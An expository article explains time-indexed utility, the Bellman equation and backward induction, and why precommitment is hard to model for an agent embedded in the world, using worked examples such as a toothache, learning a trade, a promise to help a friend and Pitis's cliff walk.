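# Time-indexed utility over world states, the Bellman equation, and why precommitment is hard to represent when the agent is part of the world

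## What does it mean to give a utility to each world state at each time?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) makes several choices, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. Playing chess and saving for old age are examples. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists model these problems in much the same way. They assign a number to each state the world could be in at each date, then look for the course of action with the highest expected total. The best-known version in economics is Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model of 1937, in which an agent adds up the rewards from different dates, usually giving later ones less weight. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the equation used to find the best course of action.

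The scheme suits an agent that is separate from what it controls, as a chess player is separate from the board. It is less suited to precommitment, which means doing something now that fixes or restricts what one will do later. The scheme can easily represent locking the biscuits in a cupboard and giving away the key. A mere resolution not to eat them is harder to represent, because it is a physical change in the brain that will make the later choice, and that brain is as much a part of the world as the cupboard is. The size of this difficulty depends on details of the scheme, so its parts need exact definitions.

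### States, actions and policies

Suppose Nora wakes on Monday with a toothache. A world state, written s, describes everything about the world at one time that matters for what happens next or for what the agent values. Three states are enough for Nora: her tooth is *aching*, *sore* (the day after treatment) or *well*. How much detail to include is a matter of judgement, and the number of states grows quickly with each added detail. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning methods, uses the running example of an office robot with 400 states, which record where the robot is, how tidy the laboratory is, whether mail is waiting, whether someone wants coffee, and whether the robot is carrying either.

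An action, a, is something the agent can do at a date. Nora can *visit* the dentist or *stay* at home. The transition function T(s'|s,a) is the probability that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. If Nora's tooth aches and she visits, she is certain to be sore the next day, so T(sore | aching, visit) = 1. If it aches and she stays at home, the next day it still aches with probability 0.8 and is well with probability 0.2. If she is sore, she is well the next day whatever she does, and once well she stays well.

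These probabilities also cover events the agent doesn't cause. The 0.2 for Nora's tooth is one example. Similarly, the robot's transition probabilities for moving down the corridor include the chance that mail arrives meanwhile. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* counts other agents' actions among such outside events, so the model treats what other people do as chance events.

A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state and time. "Visit the dentist whenever the tooth aches" and "always stay at home" are both policies. Unlike a list of things to do, a policy also covers states that may never come about.

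The horizon is the last date whose utility counts. We number the days from Monday = 0 and set Nora's horizon at Thursday = 3. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), the horizon is the agent's lifetime of m steps, and the agent cares only about the sum of utilities up to step m. With no horizon, the sum can grow without limit, so something such as discounting is needed to keep it finite.

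Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For Nora, a well day is worth 10, an aching day 4 and a sore day 1. If she visits at once, her four days are worth 4 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 25. If she always stays at home, the chance that the tooth still aches falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, so the expected utilities of the four days are 4, 5.2, 6.16 and 6.93. These total 22.29, so visiting is better. If the horizon were Wednesday, staying at home would be better, by 15.36 to 15, because only one well day would follow the sore day.

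### Attaching a date to the utility

So far Nora's numbers have depended only on the state. Time-indexed utility, u(s,t), is the number an agent gives to the world being in state s at time t, so the same state can be worth different amounts at different times.

The utility of a state may be the same at every time, so that a well day is worth 10 on any date. Or only the final date may count. If Nora is getting married on Thursday and cares about nothing else, then u(s,t) is zero for Monday to Wednesday and has the usual values on Thursday. Designers of game-playing programs often do something close to this. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends a reward of 1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 for every position before the end, because a program that earned points for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Utility may also shrink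 over time. If it halves each day, starting from Monday, a well Thursday is worth only 10/8 = 1.25.

Nora's two policies then compare as follows.

| How the date enters | Visit whenever it aches | Always stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Every day counts equally | 25 | 22.29 |
| Only Thursday counts | 10 | 6.93 |
| Each day counts half as much as the day before | 8.25 | 9.01 |

With halving weights, she does better staying at home, because treatment brings the sore day early and the good days late. If only Thursday counts, she should have the tooth treated, but she can wait until Tuesday without losing anything. The three rows differ only in how they weight the days.

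Nora's weights fall steeply, but they fall by a constant factor. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that such weights suit an agent that may die at each step with a fixed probability and does not care what happens after its death. Halving would be exactly right for Nora if she had an even chance of dying every night. We could get the same totals with undated utilities by adding a state *dead* worth 0 and putting the chance of death into the transition function. So the time index sometimes represents something that the transition function could represent instead.

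### Adding up is an assumption

All these totals rest on a default rule. A run of states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, one for each date up to the horizon N, is worth

U(s₀, …, s_N) = u(s₀,0) + u(s₁,1) + … + u(s_N,N).

Adding up a utility for the world state on each day makes a substantive claim about preferences, namely that each day's contribution does not depend on what the other days are like. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the term "reward hypothesis" for the conjecture that a sum of this kind can capture all goals and purposes.

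Ordinary preferences break the rule easily. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. This person wants wine today, having had none yesterday, and does not want it in ten days' time, knowing that there will be wine on the ninth day. No single number for "wine on day ten" captures this, because its worth depends on day nine. (One can often rescue the sum by recording yesterday's drink in today's state, at a price in the number of states.)

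Summing utility over time raises another problem when choices affect how many days there are. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, compares a short life with a single stage worth 10 and a long, barely tolerable one with eleven stages worth 1 each. The long life has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but Schwarz thinks it plainly reasonable to prefer the short one. In the theory of single choices, subtracting 2 from every number would change nothing, because only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter. Here it makes the long life worth −11 and the short one 8, so the ranking depends on where zero is set.

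Taking the average instead of the sum avoids this problem but has absurd results of its own, such as ranking a long life at −10 throughout above a short one at −11. Schwarz instead assigns one utility to the whole sequence, without requiring that it split into daily parts. That seems right as an account of what preferences can be like, but it gives up most of what makes the scheme easy to compute with. The argument from the zero point also doesn't apply to problems with a fixed horizon. Adding 5 to each of Nora's daily utilities raises every total by 20, so it changes none of her choices. For problems like hers, the sum is a reasonable default if the days contribute independently.

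### The date of the state and the date of the evaluation

The t in u(s,t) is the date on which the state occurs, which is easy to confuse with the date on which the agent evaluates it. The notation u_k(s,t) means the utility that the agent assigns, on date k, to the world being in state s on date t. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2017) separates the same two dates in a model of saving. If the value of consumption varies with the date of consumption, the consumer's tastes change with age, and she can foresee and plan for this. Variation with the date of decision is more drastic, because she may prefer a different plan next year even with the same information.

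If Nora's horizon is fixed at Thursday, being well on Thursday is worth 10 to her whether she considers it on Monday or on Tuesday. If she instead cares only about the current day and the two days after it, Thursday is beyond her horizon on Monday, so u₀(well, 3) = 0. On Tuesday it is within her horizon, so u₁(well, 3) = 10, even though nothing about Thursday has changed.

As Lattimore and Hutter point out, multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its ranking of policies, so dependence on k matters only when it changes the ratios between weights. Suppose that Nora halves a day's weight for each day it lies ahead. On Monday she gives Wednesday a weight of 1/4 and Thursday 1/8; on Wednesday she gives them 1 and 1/2. Wednesday counts twice as much as Thursday both times, so she could use weights that don't depend on k and rank policies the same way. With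 hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + t − k), she gives the two days 1/3 and 1/4 on Monday but 1 and 1/2 on Wednesday. The ratio changes from 4:3 to 2:1, so her choice between a Wednesday treat and a slightly larger Thursday one can reverse between Monday and Wednesday. Many people report this kind of reversal, preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but taking the $100 when the 30 days are up. Such changes in evaluation are one familiar motive for precommitment.

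Experiments also separate the date on which a person evaluates a payment from the date on which it is due. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia how large a payment would have to be for them to wait an extra week for it. They answered once for money due that day and once for money due in four weeks. Four weeks later they answered again for money due on the spot. Comparing the first two answers changes the payment date but keeps the evaluation date fixed. Comparing the last two changes the evaluation date but keeps the payment dates fixed. More than half of the students gave the same answer four weeks later, but about a quarter of these consistent students had treated near and distant payments differently at the start. Of the students who changed their minds over the four weeks, about half had initially shown no special impatience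 for immediate money. These are choices over small sums in a classroom, but they are evidence against inferring the effect of one date from the effect of the other.

Without the subscript, u(s,t) describes an agent whose evaluations do not depend on k. The utility can still vary with t in any way. Drouhin proves that, for consumption and saving without uncertainty, an agent with such a utility never has reason to depart from its earlier plan.

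### What the scheme takes for granted

Nora's calculation assumed that the chance of her tooth settling overnight depended only on its aching today. If a tooth that has ached for three days is less likely to settle than one that started this morning, she must split the state *aching* by how long the ache has lasted. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents this requirement, the Markov property, as a restriction on the state and not on the process. The state must include every feature of the past that makes a difference to the future. It must also include every feature of the past that affects the utilities being summed, as the wine drinker's case showed.

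The calculations also treated the agent's action as a free input. T(sore | aching, visit) has a value even if Nora is so afraid of dentists that she will certainly never go. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* says this value is not a conditional probability, despite the notation, because the probability of the action "is not part of the model". The agent can use the transition function like a table, looking up the chances of each next state for a given state and action, then comparing actions and picking the best.

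*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, and Alexei is outside it and can consider any sequence of presses. Emmy, by contrast, is inside the environment she wants to improve. Her action is one more fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others.

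The scheme does include a rule for separating an agent from its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so a person's muscles and skeleton fall outside the agent. Nora's jaw is therefore part of her environment, but it is less clear whether her frame of mind tomorrow morning is too.

Suppose that on Monday Nora stays at home and resolves to visit the dentist on Tuesday. Her resolution is not an action in this model. The only actions available on Monday were *visit* and *stay*, and she chose *stay*, so the probabilities of Tuesday's states are the same as if she had resolved nothing. Her policy may specify *visit* if she is in pain on Tuesday, but a policy is a rule, not an event that happens on Monday. Phoning the dentist and paying a deposit would change Tuesday's state, because she would then have a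 booking and less money.

Perhaps we could treat the resolution the same way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows actions that are "totally mental or computational", so we could add *resolve* to Monday's list and split Tuesday's aching state into *aching and resolved* and *aching and unresolved*. But on Tuesday *visit* and *stay* are both still free inputs, and each leads where it led before. A resolution that leaves Nora free therefore changes nothing she values, unless she would feel guilty about breaking her word, in which case the guilt would work much like the deposit. If the resolution does make her more likely to go, then her action on Tuesday depends on the state of her brain that morning. It is hard to see how that action can still be a free input, so the scheme may have no place for such a resolution.

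## How does the Bellman equation yield the best policy?

For Nora we worked out the totals of two policies and kept the one with the larger total. But her tooth can ache on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and on each of those days she can visit or stay, so she has eight policies that differ in what she does about an aching tooth. Each extra day doubles the number. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, called this the classical approach: list every feasible policy, compute what each returns, and pick the largest. He objected that it demands too much information. To act now, a person needs only a rule that gives the decision for the current state, not the decisions that every later stage will require.

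Bellman based his method on his principle of optimality. In an optimal policy, whatever the first state and first decision, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. We can therefore find the best later decisions first and build the whole policy from them.

### The equation

The value function V_t(s) is the highest expected total utility obtainable from date t on, starting in state s. At the last date, N, the agent has nothing left to choose, so

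V_N(s) = u(s,N).

At any earlier date the agent gets u(s,t) whatever it does. It then takes some action a, the world moves to state s' with probability T(s'|s,a), and the most the agent can expect from there on is V_{t+1}(s'). The best action is the one with the highest average of these later values, which gives the Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = u(s,t) + max_a Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s').

We assumed that the best plan continues in the best way from s'. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) justifies this with an exchange argument. If a better continuation existed, swapping it in would improve the full plan, so the original plan could not have been the best.

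Each value depends only on values one date later, so we can start from V_N and work back to V_0. This procedure is called backward induction.

In Bellman's general equation of 1954, the payoff depended only on the final state, but some examples in the same paper, such as one about mining gold with a machine that may break, had a payoff at every stage. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied an equation with a payoff at every stage for any system with finitely many states. It has the form above, except that his payoffs could depend on the decision and did not vary with the date. He had in mind a machine that can fail in several ways. Its state is a list of how many items it has produced since someone last examined each possible source of trouble, and the owner must decide whether to keep producing, inspect or replace parts. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*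 (2026), both rewards and transition probabilities vary with the step. This makes backward induction no harder, since it handles one date at a time.

### A worked example

Omar can learn a trade. At each of the dates 0, 1, 2 and 3 he is a *novice*, a *trainee* or *skilled*, and these states are worth 2, 0 and 10 to him, respectively. A novice can stay a novice or train, which makes him a trainee at the next date. A trainee can train or quit. If he trains, he becomes skilled with probability 0.8 and otherwise remains a trainee. If he quits, he becomes a novice again. Once skilled, he stays skilled.

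At date 3 the values are just the utilities: 2, 0 and 10. At date 2 one choice remains.

- A novice who stays gets 2 + 2 = 4, and one who trains gets 2 + 0 = 2, so he should stay.
- A trainee who trains gets 0 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and one who quits gets 0 + 2 = 2, so he should train.
- A skilled worker gets 10 + 10 = 20.

At date 1 we use these three numbers in place of the utilities. A novice who stays gets 2 + 4 = 6, but if he trains he gets 2 + 8 = 10. A trainee who trains gets 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6, against 4 for quitting. At date 0 a novice gets 2 + 10 = 12 by staying and 2 + 17.6 = 19.6 by training. The full results are these:

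| State | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 19.6 (train) | 10 (train) | 4 (stay) | 2 |
| Trainee | 27.52 (train) | 17.6 (train) | 8 (train) | 0 |
| Skilled | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The best policy depends on time, although the utilities don't. A novice should train at dates 0 and 1 but not at date 2, when too little time remains to benefit from training. If Omar starts as a novice at date 0 and follows the policy, he won't be a novice at date 2, so the instruction for novices at that date matters only to someone who starts late.

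Suppose that being a novice at date 3 is worth 20 instead of 2, perhaps because the government has promised a large grant to untrained workers on that date. The values at date 2 become 22, 20 and 20 for the novice, the trainee and the skilled worker, and at date 1 they become 24, 22 and 30. At date 0 a novice gets 2 + 24 = 26 by staying and 2 + 22 = 24 by training, so V_0(novice) = 26. Staying is now best for a novice at every date, so the change at date 3 has switched Omar's best choice at date 0 from training to staying. A trainee should quit at dates 1 and 2, but at date 0 he should still train, for an expected 28.4 against 24, because success would bring three skilled days and failure would still leave him time to quit.

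Omar has a real choice in each of two states at each of three dates, so backward induction takes six comparisons. Those six choices combine into 2⁶ = 64 policies, and the classical approach would have to evaluate all of them. With thirty dates, backward induction takes 60 comparisons, while the number of policies exceeds a billion billion.

### Why no other policy does better

So far we have relied on the exchange argument. A full proof shows that no policy can achieve more than V_t(s), and then that the policy we found achieves it. We assume there are finitely many actions, so that a maximising action always exists.

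Let V_t^π(s) be the expected total under policy π from date t on. At the last date every policy gets u(s,N), so none beats V_N(s). Now suppose that no policy beats V_{t+1} from date t+1 on, and take any policy π. In state s at date t it prescribes some action a. Then

V_t^π(s) = u(s,t) + Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}^π(s')

≤ u(s,t) + Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s')

≤ u(s,t) + max_b Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,b) V_{t+1}(s') = V_t(s).

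The middle line replaces the policy's continuation with the best one, and the last line replaces its action with the best one. Neither change can lower the total, so no policy beats V_t from date t on either. Repeating this step extends the result back to date 0.

Now let π* be a policy that takes a maximising action in every state at every date. It gets V_N(s) at the last date. If it gets V_{t+1} from date t+1 on, both inequalities become equalities, because its continuation and its action are the best available. It therefore gets V_t(s) in every state at every date, the most any policy can get.

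The proof also covers policies that choose actions randomly or depend on the past. Choosing randomly between actions gives an average of their values, which can't exceed the largest. A policy that depends on the past can continue from s' in different ways, but V_{t+1}(s') is an upper bound on the value of all of them. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same two steps, an upper bound and then a policy that attains it, for agents whose preferences depend on history. That argument requires a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to what follows.

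Several policies may tie for best. If only Thursday's utility counts, for example, it may be equally good for Nora to have her tooth treated on Monday or Tuesday. Stahl (2015), in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*, notes that the value function is unique even when the optimal rule is not, so a complete solution needs a tie-breaking rule. Any tie-breaking rule works for the proof.

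Policies can also tie because they differ only in situations the agent never reaches. If Omar starts as a novice at date 0, eight of his 64 policies give him the maximum of 19.6. They agree on the three choices he may face, and differ over what he would do as a trainee at date 0 or as a novice at dates 1 and 2. Some of them choose badly in those cases, for example by having him train at date 2. Such a policy would not be optimal if he were a novice at date 2, yet it is as good as any from where he starts. Bellman's principle is therefore true only if an optimal policy means one that is best from every state and date. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) states that the principle holds when the optimal policies are exactly those that choose best everywhere, judged by the optimal value function.

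The proof also implies that an agent satisfying its premises gains nothing from precommitment. Suppose Omar could bind himself at date 0 to a complete plan, however elaborate. That plan is a policy, so it can't give him more than V_0(novice), and he gets that much anyway by choosing the best action at each date.

### The premises

Six premises went into the proof, most of them without comment.

| Premise | Where it enters | An example of failure |
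|---|---|---|
| Utility adds up over dates | It splits the total into u(s,t) and the rest, so a better continuation always gives a better total | Wine is worth less to someone who drank it yesterday |
| The state suffices | One number, V_{t+1}(s'), limits every continuation from s', whatever happened before | A tooth is less likely to settle the longer it has ached |
| The evaluation never changes | The V_{t+1} that the agent counts on at date t is the one it maximises at date t+1 | Hyperbolic weights reverse a preference as the date approaches |
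| Transitions depend on the action, not on the policy | T(s'\|s,a) stays fixed while we swap one continuation for another | Someone predicts what the agent will do later and responds to it now |
| Choosing costs nothing | The equation takes the maximum without any charge for finding it | Deliberation uses up the time it was supposed to plan |
| The future self also maximises | The agent can use V_{t+1}, and not some lower total, when it compares actions at date t | A trainee is sure to give up |

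Economists and engineers usually discuss the first two assumptions and have standard ways of restoring them when they fail. The assumption that choosing takes no time or effort is plainly false of people. Stahl doubts that human brains can do these calculations in the time available, since the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the detail of the problem.

The premise about the future self is easy to overlook, because π* maximises at every date by definition. The theorem concerns the whole policy, so an agent that will depart from π* tomorrow should not necessarily take the action π* prescribes today. Suppose Omar knows that he always quits as soon as he becomes a trainee. If he trains at date 0, he gets 2 at date 0, nothing at date 1, and 2 at each of the last two dates as a novice, for a total of 6. If he stays a novice throughout, he gets 8. The value of 19.6 for training assumes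 that he continues with it.

The figure of 17.6 for being a trainee at date 1 therefore depends partly on a forecast of Omar's own behaviour. The forecast is that he will choose the best available action, because the equation has "max" where it could have had a description of his later conduct. If Omar could also act at date 0 to make himself less likely to quit, doing so would be worth a good deal to him, and the corollary about tying one's hands would no longer apply.

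### When there is no last date

Backward induction needs a last date to start from. Without one, Omar would collect 10 a day forever once he was skilled. His total would be infinite whether he trained at once or after a thousand days, so maximizing the total would give him no reason to train sooner.

The usual remedy is to give each date t the weight βᵗ, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 (Nora's halving weights had β = 1/2). If utilities and transitions otherwise stay the same, the problem ahead looks the same every day. The value of a state, measured from the day on which the agent is in it, then no longer depends on the date:

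V(s) = u(s) + β max_a Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V(s').

V now appears on both sides, so we can't calculate it from numbers we already have. Instead, we can guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and use the results as new guesses.

Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, gives a short proof that this works when utilities are bounded, meaning that they all lie between two fixed numbers. If two sets of guesses, f and g, differ by at most d in any state, then for each action their averages over the next states also differ by at most d, and so do the best of those averages. Multiplying by β shrinks the gap to at most βd. A step that always brings guesses closer together by a fixed factor is called a contraction.

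The Bellman equation has at most one solution. The step leaves a solution unchanged, so two solutions with a largest gap of D would have to satisfy D ≤ βD, which is possible only if D = 0. A solution exists because successive guesses change by less and less and settle on a limit (Banach's fixed-point theorem). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that after k rounds the error is at most βᵏ times the initial error.

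With β = 1/2 and initial guesses of zero, Omar's values for novice, trainee and skilled are 2, 0 and 10 after one round, 3, 4 and 15 after two, and 4, 6.4 and 17.5 after three. They approach 6.44, 8.89 and 20, and are within 0.02 of these limits after ten rounds. Each additional round gives the values that backward induction would give if the last date were one day later. In the limit the best policy is stationary, meaning that it prescribes the same action in a given state at every date. A novice should always train, because no date is too late for training to pay off.

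Light proves that no strategy, even one that depends on the whole history, achieves a higher total than the solution to the Bellman equation, and that a stationary policy attains this total if it takes an exactly maximising action in every state. Such an action may not exist when there are infinitely many to choose from. If Omar may name any whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n, each choice gives him less than the next number would. Bellman warned in 1954 that infinite processes make it hard to show that a maximum is attained, and used a supremum (the lowest number that no option exceeds) instead. Light's theorem still guarantees that, for any tolerance, however small, some stationary policy falls short of the supremum by no more than that.

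Discounting isn't always necessary. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* shows, without relying on a contraction, that the Bellman equation for journeys to a fixed destination has a unique solution and that an optimal stationary policy exists. Its conditions involve policies that are certain to reach the destination eventually. Bellman's 1957 paper doesn't use discounting either. He assumed that, whatever the decision, the chance of moving from any state to any other is at least some fixed positive minimum. He proved that the best total over N stages grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every starting state.

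### When it always pays to wait

Having finitely many actions does not guarantee an optimal stationary policy if utilities are unbounded. The economics survey credits the statistician David Blackwell with proving that such a policy exists if the number of actions is finite. But Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* also assumes finitely many states, which keeps the utilities bounded. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972) describes a case with infinitely many states and only two actions where no such policy exists.

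In their example, restated in terms of payments with β = 1/2, an agent starts in state 1. In state n it can wait, which pays nothing and leads to state n + 1, or it can stop, which pays (1 − 1/n)2ⁿ and nothing afterwards. The payments for stopping are 0, 2, 5.33, 12 and so on. Discounted to the start, stopping in state n is worth 2(1 − 1/n), which gives 0, 1, 1.33, 1.5 and so on. Stopping one step later is always worth a little more, but never stopping is worth nothing. There is no best policy, because the discounted values approach 2 but no policy reaches it.

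The highest value that the agent can approach from state n is 2ⁿ. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, because stopping gives (1 − 1/n)2ⁿ and waiting gives half of 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 2ⁿ. Waiting is therefore the maximising action in every state, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, which is the worst possible result. In the finite proof, the value of waiting always came from an actual utility at the last date. Here the value doubles with each step as discounting halves it, so waiting can keep its value without ever leading to an actual utility.

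In 1983, John Pollock posed a similar puzzle about when to drink EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the puzzle.

In such problems, precommitment can help after all. An agent that could commit in state 1 to stopping in state 100 would get 1.98. Without the commitment, it will reach state 100, see that waiting one more step would yield slightly more, and wait. Its utilities haven't changed, and it hasn't miscalculated.

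Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reach the same conclusion with a story about Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. God will expel her only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, taking any given piece gets her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. If she can bind herself, she can take the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, and is sure that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece. Declaring that she will stop at a million doesn't help, because she will have good reason to break her word when the next piece comes. They conclude that she is expelled because she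 can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

Eve's utility isn't a sum over dates, since her expulsion depends on the whole infinite pattern of her choices, but the stopping problem has an additive, discounted utility and leads to the same result. When the horizon is infinite, the claim that an agent gains nothing by precommitting therefore needs a condition beyond the six premises, such as bounded utilities with discounting, to ensure that the agent can't keep postponing the reward for ever.

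## What if the value of a state depends on how it was reached?

The proof that the Bellman equation finds the best policy assumed that utility adds up over dates and that the state includes every relevant fact about the past. The wine drinker's preferences conflicted with these assumptions, and many moral preferences do too. People care whether they kept a promise or came by their money honestly, but a description of where everyone is and what they own doesn't include these facts.

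### A promise that changes what Saturday is worth

Suppose a friend phones Carla on Thursday about his house move on Saturday. With probability 1/2 he asks her to promise her help, and she promises. Otherwise they only chat. On Saturday she can help or rest. Her utilities for the four possible histories are these:

| Thursday | Helps on Saturday | Rests on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 10 | 0 |
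| Only chatted | 4 | 6 |

Under a coarse description, Saturday morning is the same state whatever happened on Thursday. Carla's total is then a number for the call (*promising* or *chatting*) plus a number for how she spends Saturday (*helping* or *resting*), so the gap between helping and resting must be the same in both rows. The gap is 10 in the first row of the table and −2 in the second, so no choice of numbers fits.

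The coarse description also makes Carla's policy worse. A policy defined on coarse states must prescribe the same action after a promise as after a chat. Always helping has an expected value of 7 and always resting has 3, but helping only if she promised has 8.

Not every concern about the past causes this trouble. If a thief's regret is worth −5 whatever she does with the money, we can put the −5 on the day of the theft and keep the sum. If she instead enjoys stolen money half as much, a party might be worth 10 to her and a coat 6 with honest money, but 5 and 3 with stolen money. The gap is 4 with honest money and 2 with stolen money, so a sum fails again. Yet she prefers the party either way, so she can choose well without remembering where the money came from.

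Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, separate these cases with axioms. They start from the standard axioms of expected utility and add memorylessness, the requirement that the past never changes how an agent ranks gambles over the future. They prove that an agent meets these axioms exactly when the worth of a history has the form

r + m × (worth of the rest),

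where r and the positive multiplier m depend on the current step. For the thief, stealing has m = 1/2. As long as the values exist, some optimal policy then depends only on the current state. Plain sums need a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces m to be 1. Adding up is therefore more than the Bellman method strictly requires. Carla violates even memorylessness, because her promise reverses the order of her options, and no positive multiplier can do that.

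### Putting the record into the state

As with the wine drinker, the usual remedy is to add a record of the past to the state, which is called state augmentation. Carla's state needs one extra bit for whether she promised. Saturday morning splits into two states. *Helping* and *resting* also split in two, so each of the four numbers in her table gets its own state. Backward induction now works as before. Saturday morning is worth max(10, 0) = 10 if she promised and max(4, 6) = 6 if she didn't, so Thursday is worth 8.

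*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the general conditions under which adding history to the state is legitimate. Each augmented state must correspond to one original state, with the same actions and the same probabilities. Each possible history of the original problem must also correspond to exactly one history of the augmented problem, with the same utility at every step. A policy for the augmented problem is then a history-dependent policy for the original, with the same value, so solving the augmented problem also solves the original.

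One bit is also enough to reward only the first time a goal is reached, but other rewards require much more memory. Suppose an agent gets a reward each day if it rained exactly k days earlier. It has to remember whether it rained on each of the last k days, because each day's weather will determine a later reward. That takes k bits and multiplies the number of states by up to 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 for ten days and over a billion for thirty. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that this growth can be unavoidable even in the smallest equivalent model.

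How much of the past the state must record depends on what the agent cares about, not just on how far back it looks. One of their examples is a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. If we reward a dose only when there was none in the previous eight hours, and count in whole hours, the robot needs to know only how long ago the last dose was. That takes nine values (one to eight hours, or longer), while a full record of which of those eight hours included a dose takes 256.

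*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes how to build such records mechanically. Each reward rule becomes an automaton, a device with finitely many settings that change as events occur. The augmented state combines the world state with the setting of every automaton. The number of possible combinations grows multiplicatively, so three automata with five settings each could turn every world state into 125 augmented states.

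### A walk along a cliff

Instead of enlarging the state, we can change how the equation combines the present with the future, as the thief's multiplier did. Pitis (2019) argues for this in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle one 0, and the low one 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back.

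Pitis also gives utilities to some mixed walks:

- Jumping from the middle to the low path at once is worth 80, and after one more step on the middle path it is worth 70.
- Going from the high path to the middle and then the low one without delay is worth 70, and after one more step on the high path it is worth 60.

These numbers don't look irrational, but a model with three states, a fixed payoff for each kind of step, and a constant discount factor β cannot reproduce them. One more step on the middle path turns a walk worth 80 into one worth 70, so the payoff for that step must be 70 − 80β. One more step on the high path turns a walk worth 70 into one worth 60, so its payoff must be 60 − 70β. The payoff for the middle step is therefore larger by 10 − 10β. With discounting, this difference adds up over an endless walk to exactly 10, whatever β is. If β = 0.9, the middle path is worth −20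 and the high path −30. The stated utilities instead make the middle path worth 50 less than the high path.

Pitis replaces the constant β with a factor that depends on the state and the action. These numbers reproduce all the utilities above:

| Step | Payoff | Factor applied to the future |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
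| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50. Pitis derives this form of equation from seven axioms about rational planning, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh later obtained the same form from memorylessness. The factor can exceed 1, provided the future is discounted in the long run. If an agent that tries to stay high slips to the middle half the time, a factor of 1.2 on that step still gives a finite value, because each further step spent high has only 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times the weight of the one before.

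Generalised discounting is closely related to state augmentation. If we include the product of all the discount factors so far in the state, and multiply each payoff by it, the total is a plain sum again. The factors are a compact way of letting the past affect what later payoffs are worth.

Even though a constant discount can't match all the true utilities, Pitis proves that for any discount β below 1, some ordinary model has the same best policy and the same optimal values as the true utilities. In the cliff example, the model with β = 0.9 correctly implies that the agent should jump down at once. It is wrong only about walks that are not optimal.

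Those walks matter if the agent won't act optimally later. Suppose the walker is on the high path and knows that, once on the middle path, it will never dare to jump again. With Pitis's factors, jumping is worth −2 and staying high forever is worth 50, so staying is better. In the constant-discount model, jumping is worth −20 and staying high is worth −30, so jumping comes out better. As with Omar, who quit whenever he became a trainee, values that are correct if the agent acts optimally later can be a bad guide if it doesn't.

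### When only the final state counts

So far we have been enlarging what an agent may value. Restricting it is also useful, because behaviour can then conflict with every permitted utility function. The simplest restriction is to give utility only to the state at the last date, as when Nora cared only about her wedding day. This restriction doesn't suit figure skating, an example from Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, because the whole performance counts.

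Suppose also that each action leads to one known state. Then some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states have equal utility.

Suppose a tourist can travel overnight between any two of three towns, or stay where she is, and cares only about which town she is in on the last day. Her policy is always to stay. If this policy is optimal wherever she starts, the first town must be at least as good a place to end up as the other two, because she stays when she starts there. The same reasoning applies to the second and third towns, so all three must be equally good.

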